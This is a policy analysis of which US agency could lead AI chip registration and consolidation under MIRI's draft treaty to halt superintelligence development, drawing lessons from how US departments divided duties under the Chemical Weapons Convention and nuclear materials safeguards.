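# Which agency should run AI chip consolidation? Lead agencies and interagency structure under an AI treaty

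## What would the lead agency have to do?

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Developers wire these processors together into clusters, and training a model near the frontier takes thousands of chips. Nvidia in the United States designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

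That narrow supply chain interests people who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes humans at every kind of mental work. They fear that nobody could control it. Officials can find a building full of chips, count them and monitor its power use more easily than they can see what code a company is writing. This is the reasoning behind chip consolidation, which means moving AI chips from many owners and sites into a smaller number of declared, monitored facilities.

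Parts of the idea predate the current proposals. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested a registry that gives each advanced chip its own identifier, along with custody records and random audits. Belfield thought chips might be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' shared control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

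No treaty requires AI chip consolidation today. The draft discussed here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and first appeared in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as a goal to work towards, and concede that the political will for it does not exist. A government that signed would have to choose a lead agency, which is legally responsible for a task and makes decisions that stand unless a higher body overrules them. The sensible choice depends on what the work is, which the draft describes fairly specifically.

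### The chip article of the draft

The draft treaty would start as an agreement between the United States and China, with other countries joining later. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two would sit on an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and a new Coalition Technical Body would run daily operations. Article V, one of fifteen, covers chip consolidation.

The draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", a group of connected AI chips that meets a set threshold of computing power. The threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, a unit that measures different chips against the Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if somebody has networked them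 to share a job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore exceed the threshold.

The 16-chip threshold is based on how long training would take. An H100 working at half its peak speed in a low-precision format does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, an undeclared set of 16 would need a little over seven days to reach 10²² operations, where the draft's monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the outright ban begins. A lower threshold would catch more, but it would also cover more small owners and make the search harder.

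In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second limit. It extended the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the total on 16 H100s, even if the cluster's computing power is below the first limit. MIRI worried that an evader could otherwise spread one training run over many small sites.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country must locate its covered chip clusters, inventory them and consolidate them into facilities it has declared to the technical body. (A declaration is a formal report to a treaty body of what a country or company holds and where.) By the same deadline, the country must submit a register of the clusters that lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where those exist, and the connections between them. It must then update the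 register at least every 90 days. Both periods are the same in an earlier web version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The 120 days look optimistic even on the drafters' own figures. Their planning table has authorities registering clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more on day 1, clusters of 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters near the 16-chip line in year 2. The drafters consider setting a separate deadline for each size, though they worry that a slower schedule would leave more time to hide chips. A lead agency should probably expect to register most of the country's computing power within weeks, and then to spend a year or more tracking down small owners. Some of the work would come before the treaty takes effect, since the drafters assume that governments will already be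 tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by then.

Consolidation does not require the government to own the chips. A large data centre (the draft envisages sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents) can stay where it is and in private hands if it can take the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Many of the smaller clusters would have to move, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors must be able to reach every facility (the draft suggests within 12 hours of an international airport), and the technical body can require a country to concentrate its chips in fewer places.

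Once the chips are in place, a country must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, even a domestic one, and the technical body must approve it first. Emergency moves can go ahead with notice as soon as practicable. Read literally, the rule would require an American office to get permission from a body that answers to Beijing as well as Washington before a cloud company could move chips between two of its own buildings in Virginia. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site had the same 14-day notice period but gave the international side only a chance to watch.

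Inspectors may visit sites, check inventories against paperwork and travel with domestic officials while hardware is being moved. They may also carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another country suspects. The earlier web draft gave the host country 24 hours to let inspectors in and capped these visits at 20 a year.

Under Article V, a broken, surplus or retired chip counts as a working one until the technical body has coordinated certification of its destruction. Nobody may destroy chips without supervision, or salvage and resell the parts without permission. The article does not order anyone to destroy working chips, so routine destruction would mostly involve failed and outdated ones. The drafters suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to keep anyone from repairing them for use at an unmonitored site.

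Article V does not assign this work to a particular domestic agency. Article IX requires each country to create or empower a domestic agency, but that agency enforces limits on AI research. The gap matters more in the current text than in the earlier one because national governments now have more to do. They monitor the consolidation themselves, with the technical body coordinating, whereas the earlier text gave the monitoring to a central international agency.

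### Nine domestic tasks

For American officials, Article V and the articles around it come to nine tasks.

1. Write the rules. Somebody has to turn the treaty definition into regulations that a university computing office can follow, and the draft has loose ends. A covered cluster is one above 16 H100-equivalents, while the exemption is for sets below 16, so two eight-chip H100 servers, at exactly 16, fall under neither. The technical body's director could also change the threshold at once, for up to thirty days, if delay posed a security risk. The task calls for a regulator with engineers and lawyers on staff, and a statute that lets it amend its rules in days.

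2. Collect declarations. Every owner above the line has to file one. The big cloud companies have compliance departments for this. A physics department with three servers doesn't, and may not know that the rule exists. An agency that already takes filings from business, and knows how to protect trade secrets, would start with an advantage.

3. Keep the register. The nearest model is nuclear safeguards: the accounting, reporting and inspection that show nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons. The work suits an agency with patient record-keepers and very good information security, because a complete register would also be a map of every important computing site in the country.

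4. Search for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to do this together. The methods change with the size of the target. Satellite images and power use give away a site with 10,000 chips. For a cluster of 100 or fewer, the drafters look to sting operations, black-market monitoring and offers to buy the hardware, with sales records from firms such as Nvidia and Dell as a partial check. How far down this works is an open question. *Is a pause enforceable*, an online announcement of a paper that compares eight treaty-verification proposals, raises the possibility that every such policy has a breakdown point, a size below which a training run is too small to catch. The agency needs investigators who can demand records and enter premises, and a working link to the intelligence services.

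5. Take custody and move the hardware. This means trucks, guards, insurance and space in data centres that may not exist yet. It also means money. The drafters point to eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, and to milder inducements such as subsidised electricity for owners who bring their chips in voluntarily. Few regulators have ever done anything like it. A military or nuclear-weapons organisation has.

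6. Host inspectors. A host team, the government officials who receive and accompany international inspectors at a site, would have to take Chinese officials through privately owned American data centres. For some sites this would be close to permanent, since any training run above the monitoring threshold needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on the premises. The team needs security officers who can protect company and military secrets without obstructing the visit, which takes practice.

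7. Supervise destruction. An official watches, confirms that the method is an approved one and signs the certificate. A small technical inspectorate could handle it, provided it can match serial numbers to the register.

8. Punish violations. Fines and lost permits may be enough for a careless owner. Somebody who hides a cluster on purpose is a matter for criminal investigators, and in the American system the Justice Department would bring the prosecution whichever agency led the programme.

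9. Report abroad. The register, the transfer notices and the destruction certificates all go to the technical body. Under the draft's dispute procedure a country has five days to answer another's inquiry. This is the job of a national authority, the body a country names as its contact point with a treaty organisation and the other parties. It calls for diplomats, but diplomats who can get an answer out of the register-keepers the same day.

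The workload would also change over time. Rule-writing, first declarations and the moving of hardware would be concentrated in the opening months, when the agency would need many people quickly. The register, inspections and reports would continue for as long as the halt lasts, which Scher and colleagues say could be decades. An agency built for the first phase could be badly suited to the second. Tasks 2 and 4 also conflict, because a university is less likely to ask for help with its form if the same office runs sting operations.

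### The candidates and the four tests

No American agency now does all nine kinds of work, so the lead agency would have to borrow staff and powers from others. That calls for an interagency group, a standing committee of departments that coordinates policy and settles their disputes. The lead agency and the national authority could be separate bodies, with one department compiling the register and another submitting it to the technical body. Six candidates are worth considering for the lead.

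- The State Department negotiates treaties and speaks for the United States in the bodies that run them.
- The Commerce Department houses the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, including those on AI chips, and industry's duties under the chemical weapons treaty.
- The Defense Department has guards, transport and secure sites, and a budget on the right scale.
- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, with some of the world's largest supercomputers, and the nuclear weapons complex.
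- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent regulator, licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants and materials.
- A compute authority would be a new body whose main job is to register, hold or regulate large amounts of AI computing power.

Four tests separate the candidate agencies. Enforcement comes first because 120 days is too little time to hire a team of investigators, so the agency would have to rely on the staff and legal powers it has on day one. Expertise means knowing chips and data centres well enough to notice when a declaration is implausible, for instance when the power bill is too high for the number of chips declared.

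The third test is judicial deference, the weight a court gives to an agency's reading of a law or its technical judgment. It matters because the programme takes half-million-dollar assets from people who have done nothing wrong, and some of them will sue. A judge may then have to decide whether the agency was right to treat two machines in different rooms as one cluster.

The lead agency would also have to guard against regulatory capture, a regulator's steady tendency to serve the industry it oversees instead of the purpose set by law. People think consolidation could work because there are so few companies to watch; Belfield thought that rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the biggest. Those companies would have more money and engineers than any of the candidate agencies, and the lead agency would need their sales records and technical help from the first week.

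## How did the United States divide the chemical weapons treaty among its departments?

Private companies in the United States already file declarations and admit foreign inspectors to their plants under an arms-control treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention came into force on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons, gave members ten years to destroy the ones they held, and opens part of each member's civilian chemical industry to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Five American departments share the work, and the lead department at a given site depends mostly on who owns the site.

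### Who leads where

Article VII(4) of the Convention requires each member to designate or establish a national authority. Congress chose the State Department in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998. OpenJurist's *22 USC 6711* makes the Secretary of State the authority's director and has the department carry out the law with an interagency group that includes the Attorney General and the heads of Commerce, Defense and Energy. Congress told the president to decide by executive order which department would write the rules for industry.

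President Clinton signed *Executive Order 13128* (Federal Register, 1999) on 25 June 1999. Under the order, Commerce writes the declaration rules for industry, but State sets the date for them and must approve them, in coordination with the interagency group, before Commerce issues them. Commerce also obtains and executes inspection warrants. If an investigation turns up a possible crime under the federal ban on chemical weapons, the case goes to the FBI. The Supreme Court later read that ban narrowly in *Bond v. United States*.

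Presidential Decision Directive 70, from December 1999, named a lead agency for each kind of site. Defense leads at its own sites, Energy at its own, and Commerce at private ones, while State acts as national authority and chairs the interagency group. State's regulations (eCFR, *Part 103—Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*) make the same split in more detail. Energy's sites include the national laboratories and the nuclear weapons complex, and a site that a contractor runs for a department counts as the department's own. Any other agency can take charge of its own facilities by telling State that it doesn't want Commerce's rules to apply to them.

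The same division of AI chips would give Energy the supercomputers at its laboratories, Defense the military clusters, and Commerce nearly everything else. It works for chemical plants because they stay in one place and rarely change owners, but consolidation means moving chips. If the government moved a university's servers to a national laboratory, responsibility for registering and inspecting them would pass from Commerce to Energy. The chemical weapons arrangements have no rule for such a handover, so someone would have to write one. Chips that a cloud company owns but reserves for military work would be even harder to assign to a department.

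Responsibility within State has moved between bureaus. The undated *Executive Order* page of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, which State and Commerce jointly sponsor, lists State's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. In its 2025 reorganisation, State merged its arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus into a single Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, which took over the chemical weapons work. The legal position did not change, because Congress had named the department rather than a bureau. In July 2026, State's published regulations still listed an office in the "Bureau of Arms Control" as the contact for reporting violations, and still used a name for BIS that Commerce dropped in 2002.

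Other countries have put the national authority in various parts of government. Britain has it in the energy department. Germany gives the role to its Foreign Office but has its export-control agency collect industry's declarations, which is close to the American split. Australia uses its Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which also handles nuclear safeguards. India set up a separate body under the Cabinet Secretariat.

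### One inspection of a private plant

The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by the risk that they will be used in weapons, with Schedule 1 the most dangerous. It also covers a fourth group, other organic chemicals that plants make in bulk. The steps below apply to a private plant that handles a Schedule 2 chemical. They come mainly from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 716*, the rules for routine inspections, as of April 2026.

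The OPCW notifies State at least 48 hours before its team reaches the plant. State must then send written notice to the owner and the operator within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the inspectors' names, the timing of the visit and the reason the OPCW picked the site. Under the U.S. Code, no treaty inspection can take place in the country without State's authorisation.

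BIS meanwhile messages the plant's contact person to ask whether the company consents to the inspection and wants help preparing. The help is free, and an advance team usually arrives in the area a day or two after the OPCW's notice. If the company has not consented within four hours, BIS asks a judge for a warrant.

Under the U.S. Code, a company may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", but refusing a routine one gains it little. The government files an affidavit showing, among other things, that the plant must report under the Act, that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure and that the visit would not exceed the yearly limits. A judge must then promptly issue an administrative warrant, normally without hearing from the company. Once the government has the warrant, wilfully blocking the inspectors is an offence.

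On the day of an inspection, Commerce leads the host team. The U.S. Code requires an FBI special agent on every visit to a private plant and bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace-safety regulator. Congress presumably wanted companies to admit inspectors without fearing an unrelated pollution case. State had to reimburse the FBI up to $2 million in total for its agents during the first two years. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*, the original plan also put officials from Defense's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which specializes in this work, on each team.

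The plant's managers brief the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors then look over the production area, interview staff and review records going back to the start of the previous year. If the company objects to a request, the leader of the host team decides whether the request is reasonable. If Commerce doubts that a request for a chemical sample meets the legal conditions, State decides in coordination with the interagency group. No sample may leave the United States for analysis.

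Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go over their preliminary findings with the host team and plant representatives. The OPCW's final report arrives later, and BIS passes it to the company, which has at least seven working days to comment. The company also has 90 days to report what the visit cost it.

The rules vary with the danger of the chemical:

| Type of site | Subject to inspection above | Notice to State | Longest routine visit | Visits per year |
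|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | 24 hours before the team enters the country (72 for a first visit) | Set in a site agreement | Set by the OPCW according to risk |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kilograms to 10 metric tons, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours | 2 per site |
| Schedule 3 | 200 metric tons | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | 2 per site, and 20 nationwide together with the next group |
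| Other organic chemicals | 200 metric tons | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | 2 per site, within the same 20 |

For the two lower-risk groups, BIS has to host at most 20 one-day visits a year. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could be at a single busy data centre all year round. BIS's procedures would transfer fairly well to a chip treaty, but its host teams have never worked on anything close to that scale.

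The graded thresholds are worth borrowing. A Schedule 2 plant must file a declaration at a tenth of the quantity that makes it subject to inspection, so the government receives declarations from many more sites than it has to escort inspectors through. MIRI's draft uses one threshold for both declaration and consolidation. An American agency that had to register thousands of small clusters might well want a second, higher threshold for routine inspections.

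Some of the protections would be harder to copy in an AI treaty. Inspectors may not look at a company's research, pricing, sales or personnel data unless the Convention requires it. A chemical plant can show that it is complying without revealing its research, but an AI company probably can't, because inspectors approving a training run have to know what the company is training.

Challenge inspections follow a stricter procedure. The OPCW need give State only 12 hours' notice before its team enters the country, but if the site's owner refuses, the government must get a criminal search warrant by showing a judge probable cause that somebody has broken the law. Another country's suspicion might not be enough. The president can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, pointed out that this power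 directly contradicts the Convention, which requires members to accept challenge inspections anywhere on their territory, and that the ban on sending samples abroad also undercuts the Convention. Congress wrote both exemptions into the Act, and the White House did not fight them. If Congress were asked to let Chinese officials into American data centres, it would surely want exemptions at least as broad, and China could then ask for the same ones.

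### One fine, two departments

Punishing a company that breaks the rules takes both State and Commerce. If a plant turns inspectors away despite a warrant, for example, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigates under its *Part 719*. The BIS director of export enforcement can then send the company a draft of the charges and invite it to settle. If there is no settlement, the director asks the Secretary of State to open the case. The Secretary does so by issuing a formal notice of the violation and the proposed fine, which Commerce's lawyers deliver.

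The company can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the executive branch. State is the party to the case, yet Commerce's lawyers argue it. After the judge rules, the Secretary of State has 30 days to change or cancel the decision, and gets a recommendation from Commerce if the case goes to a full review. Otherwise the ruling stands as the government's final order. The company then has 30 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. (Recent Supreme Court rulings raise doubts about fines that agencies impose in-house, which is a matter for the discussion of the courts.)

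State has less discretion over these cases than its signature suggests. Under the eCFR text, the Secretary grants Commerce's request to open a case if it is lawful, and likewise approves a lawful settlement that Commerce has negotiated. The rules also provide for the Secretary refusing a settlement, in which case the proceedings continue, so State has some room to object. But it has no general right to drop a lawful case at the outset because the timing is diplomatically awkward. Its main discretion comes at the end, when it reviews the judge's decision.

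This odd-looking way to collect a fine seems to have a historical explanation. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State gives the notice and imposes the penalty. Clinton's order could not change that, so it gave Commerce all of the penalty process except the functions the Act reserves for State.

Splitting the job between State and Commerce has led to small inconsistencies in their regulations. State's regulations set the maximum fine at $48,119 for each day a company obstructs an inspection and $9,624 for each record-keeping violation, including a failure to declare. Commerce's still list the original $25,000 and $5,000. State gives a company 15 days to request a hearing, while Commerce gives it 15 business days. A company's lawyer has to read both sets and work out which one applies.

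These fines would not deter a chip owner. The fine for failing to declare a 16-chip cluster worth $500,000 would be at most about 2 per cent of the cluster's value per violation. The process is also slow. A company can take 15 days to ask for a hearing and another 30 to answer the charges, the Secretary's review can take 30 more, and the company then has 30 to appeal. These steps can take 105 days, not counting the hearing itself, while MIRI's draft allows 120 days for the whole first round of consolidation. There are also criminal penalties, but the maximum for obstruction or missing records is a year in prison. A chip programme would need larger fines and some power to secure the hardware while a case was pending.

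### The dispute that held up the order

The departments took a long time to agree on the division of labour, and the United States was breaking the treaty while they argued. The Senate had approved the Convention only days before it took effect in April 1997. Members' first industry declarations were due within 30 days of that date, according to Levy, or by July 1997, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States declared its weapons sites but could not declare its chemical industry, because no law yet required companies to report.

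Congress passed that law on 21 October 1998, nearly 18 months after the treaty took effect. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*, an essay from mid-1999, blamed the delay on neglect and political games between Congress and the White House. Clinton took another eight months to sign the order. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation* attributes six of those months to a "turf battle" between State and Commerce, and Smithson also describes agencies squabbling over rank. The resulting order reads like a compromise, with Commerce writing the rules and State holding the power to approve them.

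Commerce then moved fairly quickly. It published draft rules in the Federal Register on 21 July 1999, as *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). It took comments until 20 August and issued the final version on 30 December. Companies had until 30 March 2000 to file their declarations. State expected to send the declarations for Schedules 1 and 2 to The Hague by 28 April, almost exactly three years after the treaty took effect, and inspections of American plants were to begin in May.

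Of the 32 months between the treaty's entry into force and the final rule, Congress and the White House took nearly 18, the order took eight and the rules took six. The quarrel between the departments accounts for about a fifth of the delay. That is less than is often assumed, but those six months are still longer than the 120 days in MIRI's draft. The last stage alone also took longer than that. Commerce needed 188 days from the signing of the order to issue the final rule, even though the United States was already in breach of the treaty, and companies then had three months to fill in the forms. To meet the draft's deadline, a government would have to choose the lead agency and write the rules before the treaty took effect.

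Because of the delay, the OPCW moved some of the inspections it had planned in the United States for 1999 to other countries. European governments complained that they had already borne close to 60 per cent of the industry inspections in 1998. Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections on their own soil until the United States submitted its declarations. The Convention survived, since it had more than 120 members by then and could tolerate one late member for a while. MIRI's agreement would begin with two members. If the United States missed the first deadline because two of its departments could not agree, China would have good grounds to suspend its own consolidation.

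The new rules did not settle everything. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (as BIS was then called) reported that it had prepared by hiring and certifying staff, holding mock inspections and running seminars with the chemical industry's trade associations. But the Arms Control Association reported that Commerce, citing a shortage of money and staff, planned to host far fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted. It would take one team at a time, with at least a week between visits, partly to protect trade secrets. Before it took on the role, the bureau had promised Congress to keep companies' costs down and their confidential information safe. Both aims are sensible for an agency that depends on companies' cooperation, but they also gave it reasons to go slowly.

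### Destroying the stockpile

Destroying the weapons was a separate job, led by the Defense Department, which owned them and had the Army do the work. The stockpile peaked at roughly 30,600 tons of nerve and blister agent, according to PolicyRisk, a reference website. The Army kept it at nine storage sites and began destroying it well before the Convention existed.

The Army's first choice was to burn the weapons. People living near the depots objected, and in 1996 Congress ordered a search for alternatives under a new programme, separate from the Army's incineration effort. By June 1999, two years into the ten that the treaty allowed, the Army had chosen methods for two depots, according to the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1999). At Aberdeen in Maryland, it would neutralise the mustard agent chemically and then use bacteria to break down what remained. At Newport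 in Indiana, it would neutralise the nerve agent VX and then break down the residue in very hot water under high pressure. The depots at Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky still had no agreed method.

Those two depots finished last. The United States missed the treaty's original deadline of April 2007, obtained an extension to April 2012 and missed that too. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) reported that by early 2020 the country had destroyed over 90 per cent of the stockpile and Defense expected to finish by 31 December 2023, a deadline set by Congress. The Army destroyed the last weapons on 7 July 2023, within Congress's deadline but eleven years after the treaty's extended one. PolicyRisk puts the cost at about $42 billion since 1985.

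A department with ample money, secure sites and undisputed authority still missed the original deadline by sixteen years. Much of the delay arose because nerve agent can leak, and each method of destroying it had to satisfy environmental law and local residents. The Army reported 19 leaks in 2019 alone, though it said the public was not exposed. Chips pose no such danger, and an industrial shredder can destroy one in seconds, so the Army's record shouldn't be read as a forecast for chips. It does show that naming one strong lead agency doesn't stop local opposition from reshaping a programme, or Congress from setting up a second organisation beside the first.

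Defense also hosted international inspectors at the weapons sites, and its experience made it a difficult host. Its On-Site Inspection Agency had worked on arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union since 1988. Smithson describes an early OPCW visit when the inspectors brought the wrong plug adapter. The American escorts would neither lend them one nor let them buy one nearby, because a new adapter would not have been on the approved equipment list. Another time, the escorts rejected equipment because the label on its sealing tape did not match the name in the paperwork. More seriously, they tried to limit the inspectors to tagging two munitions in each storage magazine, which left little basis for checking the inventory. Relations improved on some later visits. A Defense-led host team at an AI data centre would know how to protect secrets, but it might restrict inspectors so much that the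 other side stopped trusting the inspections.

The biggest difference between the stockpile and AI chips is ownership. The Army was destroying its own property. It knew where the weapons were, had no owner to compensate, and was destroying weapons the military no longer wanted. It also moved them very little, because Congress had forbidden it to take stockpiled munitions out of the state where they were stored, so it built a destruction plant at each site. Chip consolidation would take working machines from owners who are earning money with them, and would truck many of those machines elsewhere. The Defense Department got very little practice at taking property from owners or transporting it during its thirty-odd years of destroying chemical weapons.

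Under Commerce's side of the treaty, chemical companies have to report, keep records, admit inspectors and occasionally hand over a sample, but they keep their plants and go on selling their products. Neither department has had to take valuable property from private owners under this treaty. Congress did foresee that even a short inspection might harm a company, perhaps by leaking a trade secret, and the U.S. Code lets owners bring claims in the Court of Federal Claims if inspectors or American officials take property without just compensation. Such claims would be routine in a chip programme, because every owner of a cluster too small to stay where it is could bring one. The lead agency would need appraisers and a compensation fund before it moved the first server.

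## How do the nuclear regulator and the Energy Department share safeguards?

Nuclear material moves between private and government sites. Universities borrow plutonium from the government, and waste firms take away what is left over. The United States has recorded such movements in one national database since 1965, and two agencies share the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects private holders, while the Energy Department oversees its own sites and the contractors that run them.

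### Where the line runs

Congress divided nuclear oversight in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC. Ponangi and Lutz (2025), in *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*, trace the legal basis for this division to the definition of "person" in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A person needs an NRC licence to run a reactor, but the definition excludes the Energy Department and its contractors. The president can also exclude the Defense Department and its contractors.

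The NRC oversees 94 commercial power reactors and 29 research and test reactors, but it has never licensed Energy's large research reactors at Oak Ridge and in Idaho. Military reactors can come under the NRC, Energy or the Army. The NRC is due to license a small reactor planned for Eielson Air Force Base, Energy is authorising a mobile one called Project Pele, and a test reactor at White Sands runs on an Army permit. Oversight of military computing clusters would probably be just as divided without a specific rule for them.

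The agencies' responsibilities overlap where Energy owns material that a private licensee holds. In September 2007, 101 outside facilities held such material. The NRC regulates the holder, but Energy must eventually dispose of the material. Chip consolidation could create many similar cases, for instance if the government bought a university's servers and left them running in a private data centre.

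### One set of books

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Department rely on the same accounting database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of Energy that looks after the weapons stockpile, manages it through a contractor in Germantown, Maryland. The database cost about $4 million a year to run, according to *Nuclear Material* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. That is roughly the price of eight 16-chip clusters. Energy paid 56 per cent of the cost and the NRC paid the rest. About 420 organisations, including power companies, universities and weapons sites, reported to the database and generated about a million transaction records a year. Energy's sites report on 17 materials, and NRC licensees report on eight of those.

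Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Improvements to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System* (2008), licensees that ship a gram or more of plutonium or enriched uranium must report it by the close of the next working day, and those that receive it must report within ten days. Licensees holding at least a gram must also file an inventory every year. The commission and the Energy Department use the same forms, so a licensee that owes data to both can file one report.

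The main check compares a laboratory's reported inventory with the balance projected from its transactions. Suppose a laboratory starts the year with 200 grams of enriched uranium, receives 50 and ships 30. The projected balance is 220 grams. If the laboratory reports an inventory of 215, the NRC notifies it, and the laboratory has 30 days to resolve the difference. Analysts can also compare the shipper's report with the receiver's, since a mismatch can reveal missing material or a mistyped figure. *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*, by Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree, describes two rounds of checking before these comparisons. Software catches formatting and coding errors, and then analysts review the submission by hand and contact the site about anything odd.

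### How the records went wrong

This system worked badly for decades. In a 2001 audit, *Accounting for Government-Owned Nuclear Materials Provided to Non-Department Domestic Facilities*, the Energy Department's inspector general found that the database still showed substantial amounts of plutonium at two licensed facilities that no longer existed. Of 1,050 records for private licensees, 180 had negative balances, as if the holders had returned more than they received. In 1989, NRC staff had retrieved a plutonium source from an unsecured part of a high school, which had received it in the 1960s. Nobody at the school knew about it, and the database had no record of it. The auditors found no sign that anyone had diverted material, but the Energy Department had never comprehensively checked the balances against what licensees held.

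Much of the problem came from licensees with small holdings. Until 2009, a licensee had to file a yearly inventory only if its licence allowed it more than 350 grams. Licensees below that threshold seldom shipped anything, so they seldom reported, and in time their staff forgot that the database existed. The NRC's 2008 rule lowered the threshold to one gram, which brought in about 200 more licensees. NRC staff rejected intermediate thresholds because each would have left some holders with no regular duty to report.

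A follow-up audit, *The Department's Management of Nuclear Materials Provided to Domestic Licensees* (2009), found that the Energy Department could not properly account for its material at 15 of the 40 facilities reviewed. During a clean-up of its records in 2004, the department had written off more than 20 kilograms of enriched uranium and plutonium, along with 194 tonnes of less sensitive uranium, without investigating where any of it had gone. The auditors also found a 32-gram plutonium source in a storage area at a college that had received it from another college in 1986. The source had stayed on the sender's account until 2004 and had never been added to the recipient's.

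The division between the agencies made this worse. Energy owned the material, but its officials said they had no authority to check a licensee's stock on site. The NRC had inspectors, but its reporting rules left out some things that Energy wanted to track, such as much of the depleted uranium. Three licensees that wanted to return material had heard nothing from the department. Energy was also partly to blame. Its own rules required it to get written confirmation from licensees every year, and it hadn't done so. Repeated reorganisations had also left no office in charge of much of the material.

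By 2016, after about fifteen years, the two agencies had improved their tracking of foreign-supplied material. GAO tested some of the procedures and found them generally reliable, though a few facilities still carried negative balances for long periods.

### From grams to serial numbers

A chip register could copy much of this arrangement. Two regulators can share one register if they accept the same forms, and having both the sender and the receiver report each transfer is an easy safeguard. An American agency would probably want transfer reports by the next day, because if it relied only on the 90-day updates in MIRI's draft, it would be correcting mistakes up to three months old.

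The history of the 350-gram line is also relevant to small clusters. A higher threshold for routine inspections, like the one for chemical plants, still seems sensible, but setting a higher threshold for reporting would be a mistake, because a physics department that never has to file anything will forget that it is on the register. The office that keeps the register should also have a clear right to visit the sites, or a standing arrangement with an agency that has one.

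In one respect, chips are much easier to track than uranium. Nuclear material decays, some of it is lost in ordinary processing, and one gram of enriched uranium looks much like another. Facilities even exchange the foreign conditions attached to their uranium on paper, without moving the uranium, and GAO counted 817 such exchanges in twelve years. Chips with serial numbers can be checked individually, so an inspector can choose fifty numbers at random and ask to see those chips.

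But the quantities of chips are far larger. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would need 10,000 entries, and a hundred such sites would produce as many records in their first declaration as the nuclear database handled in a year. The agencies could not simply add these records to the nuclear software. Rubenstone and colleagues report that nobody has rebuilt its underlying platform for some time, and that analysts still retype some reports by hand.

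The NRC also starts with a list of the private organisations that hold these nuclear materials, because they need a licence first. A chip agency would have no such list, since anybody with enough money can buy AI chips and most owners have never had to tell the government. The nuclear system therefore offers no precedent for searching for undeclared clusters, which is likely to be the hardest part of the job.

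Chips also lose their value within a few years, while plutonium stays dangerous for thousands, so server owners will constantly be replacing hardware. Old chips stay on the register until somebody certifies their destruction, and universities could easily end up with cupboards full of them, much like the plutonium in the college store. The agency would need to make disposal quick and free. Slow paperwork would also cost chip owners more than it costs uranium owners, because a server that sits idle for three months while two offices settle a disagreement over a form is worth noticeably less afterwards.

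### Letting the international inspectors in

As one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States has no duty to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it does so voluntarily. Under its safeguards agreement, it gives the IAEA a list of eligible civilian facilities, from which the IAEA chooses. Rubenstone and colleagues put the current selection at four commercial sites with limited safeguards and one government store, with full safeguards, for material no longer needed for defence. The nuclear database generates the reports for all five. American officials have therefore had rather little practice with inspections, whereas MIRI's draft would open every declared chip facility to inspectors.

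The Additional Protocol, a later agreement, gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared nuclear activities. The United States took more than a decade to bring its own version into force.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The United States signs | June 1998 | – |
| The Senate consents | March 2004 | 69 |
| The implementing act becomes law | December 2006 | 33 |
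| President Bush signs the executive order | February 2008 | 14 |
| The protocol enters into force | January 2009 | 11 |

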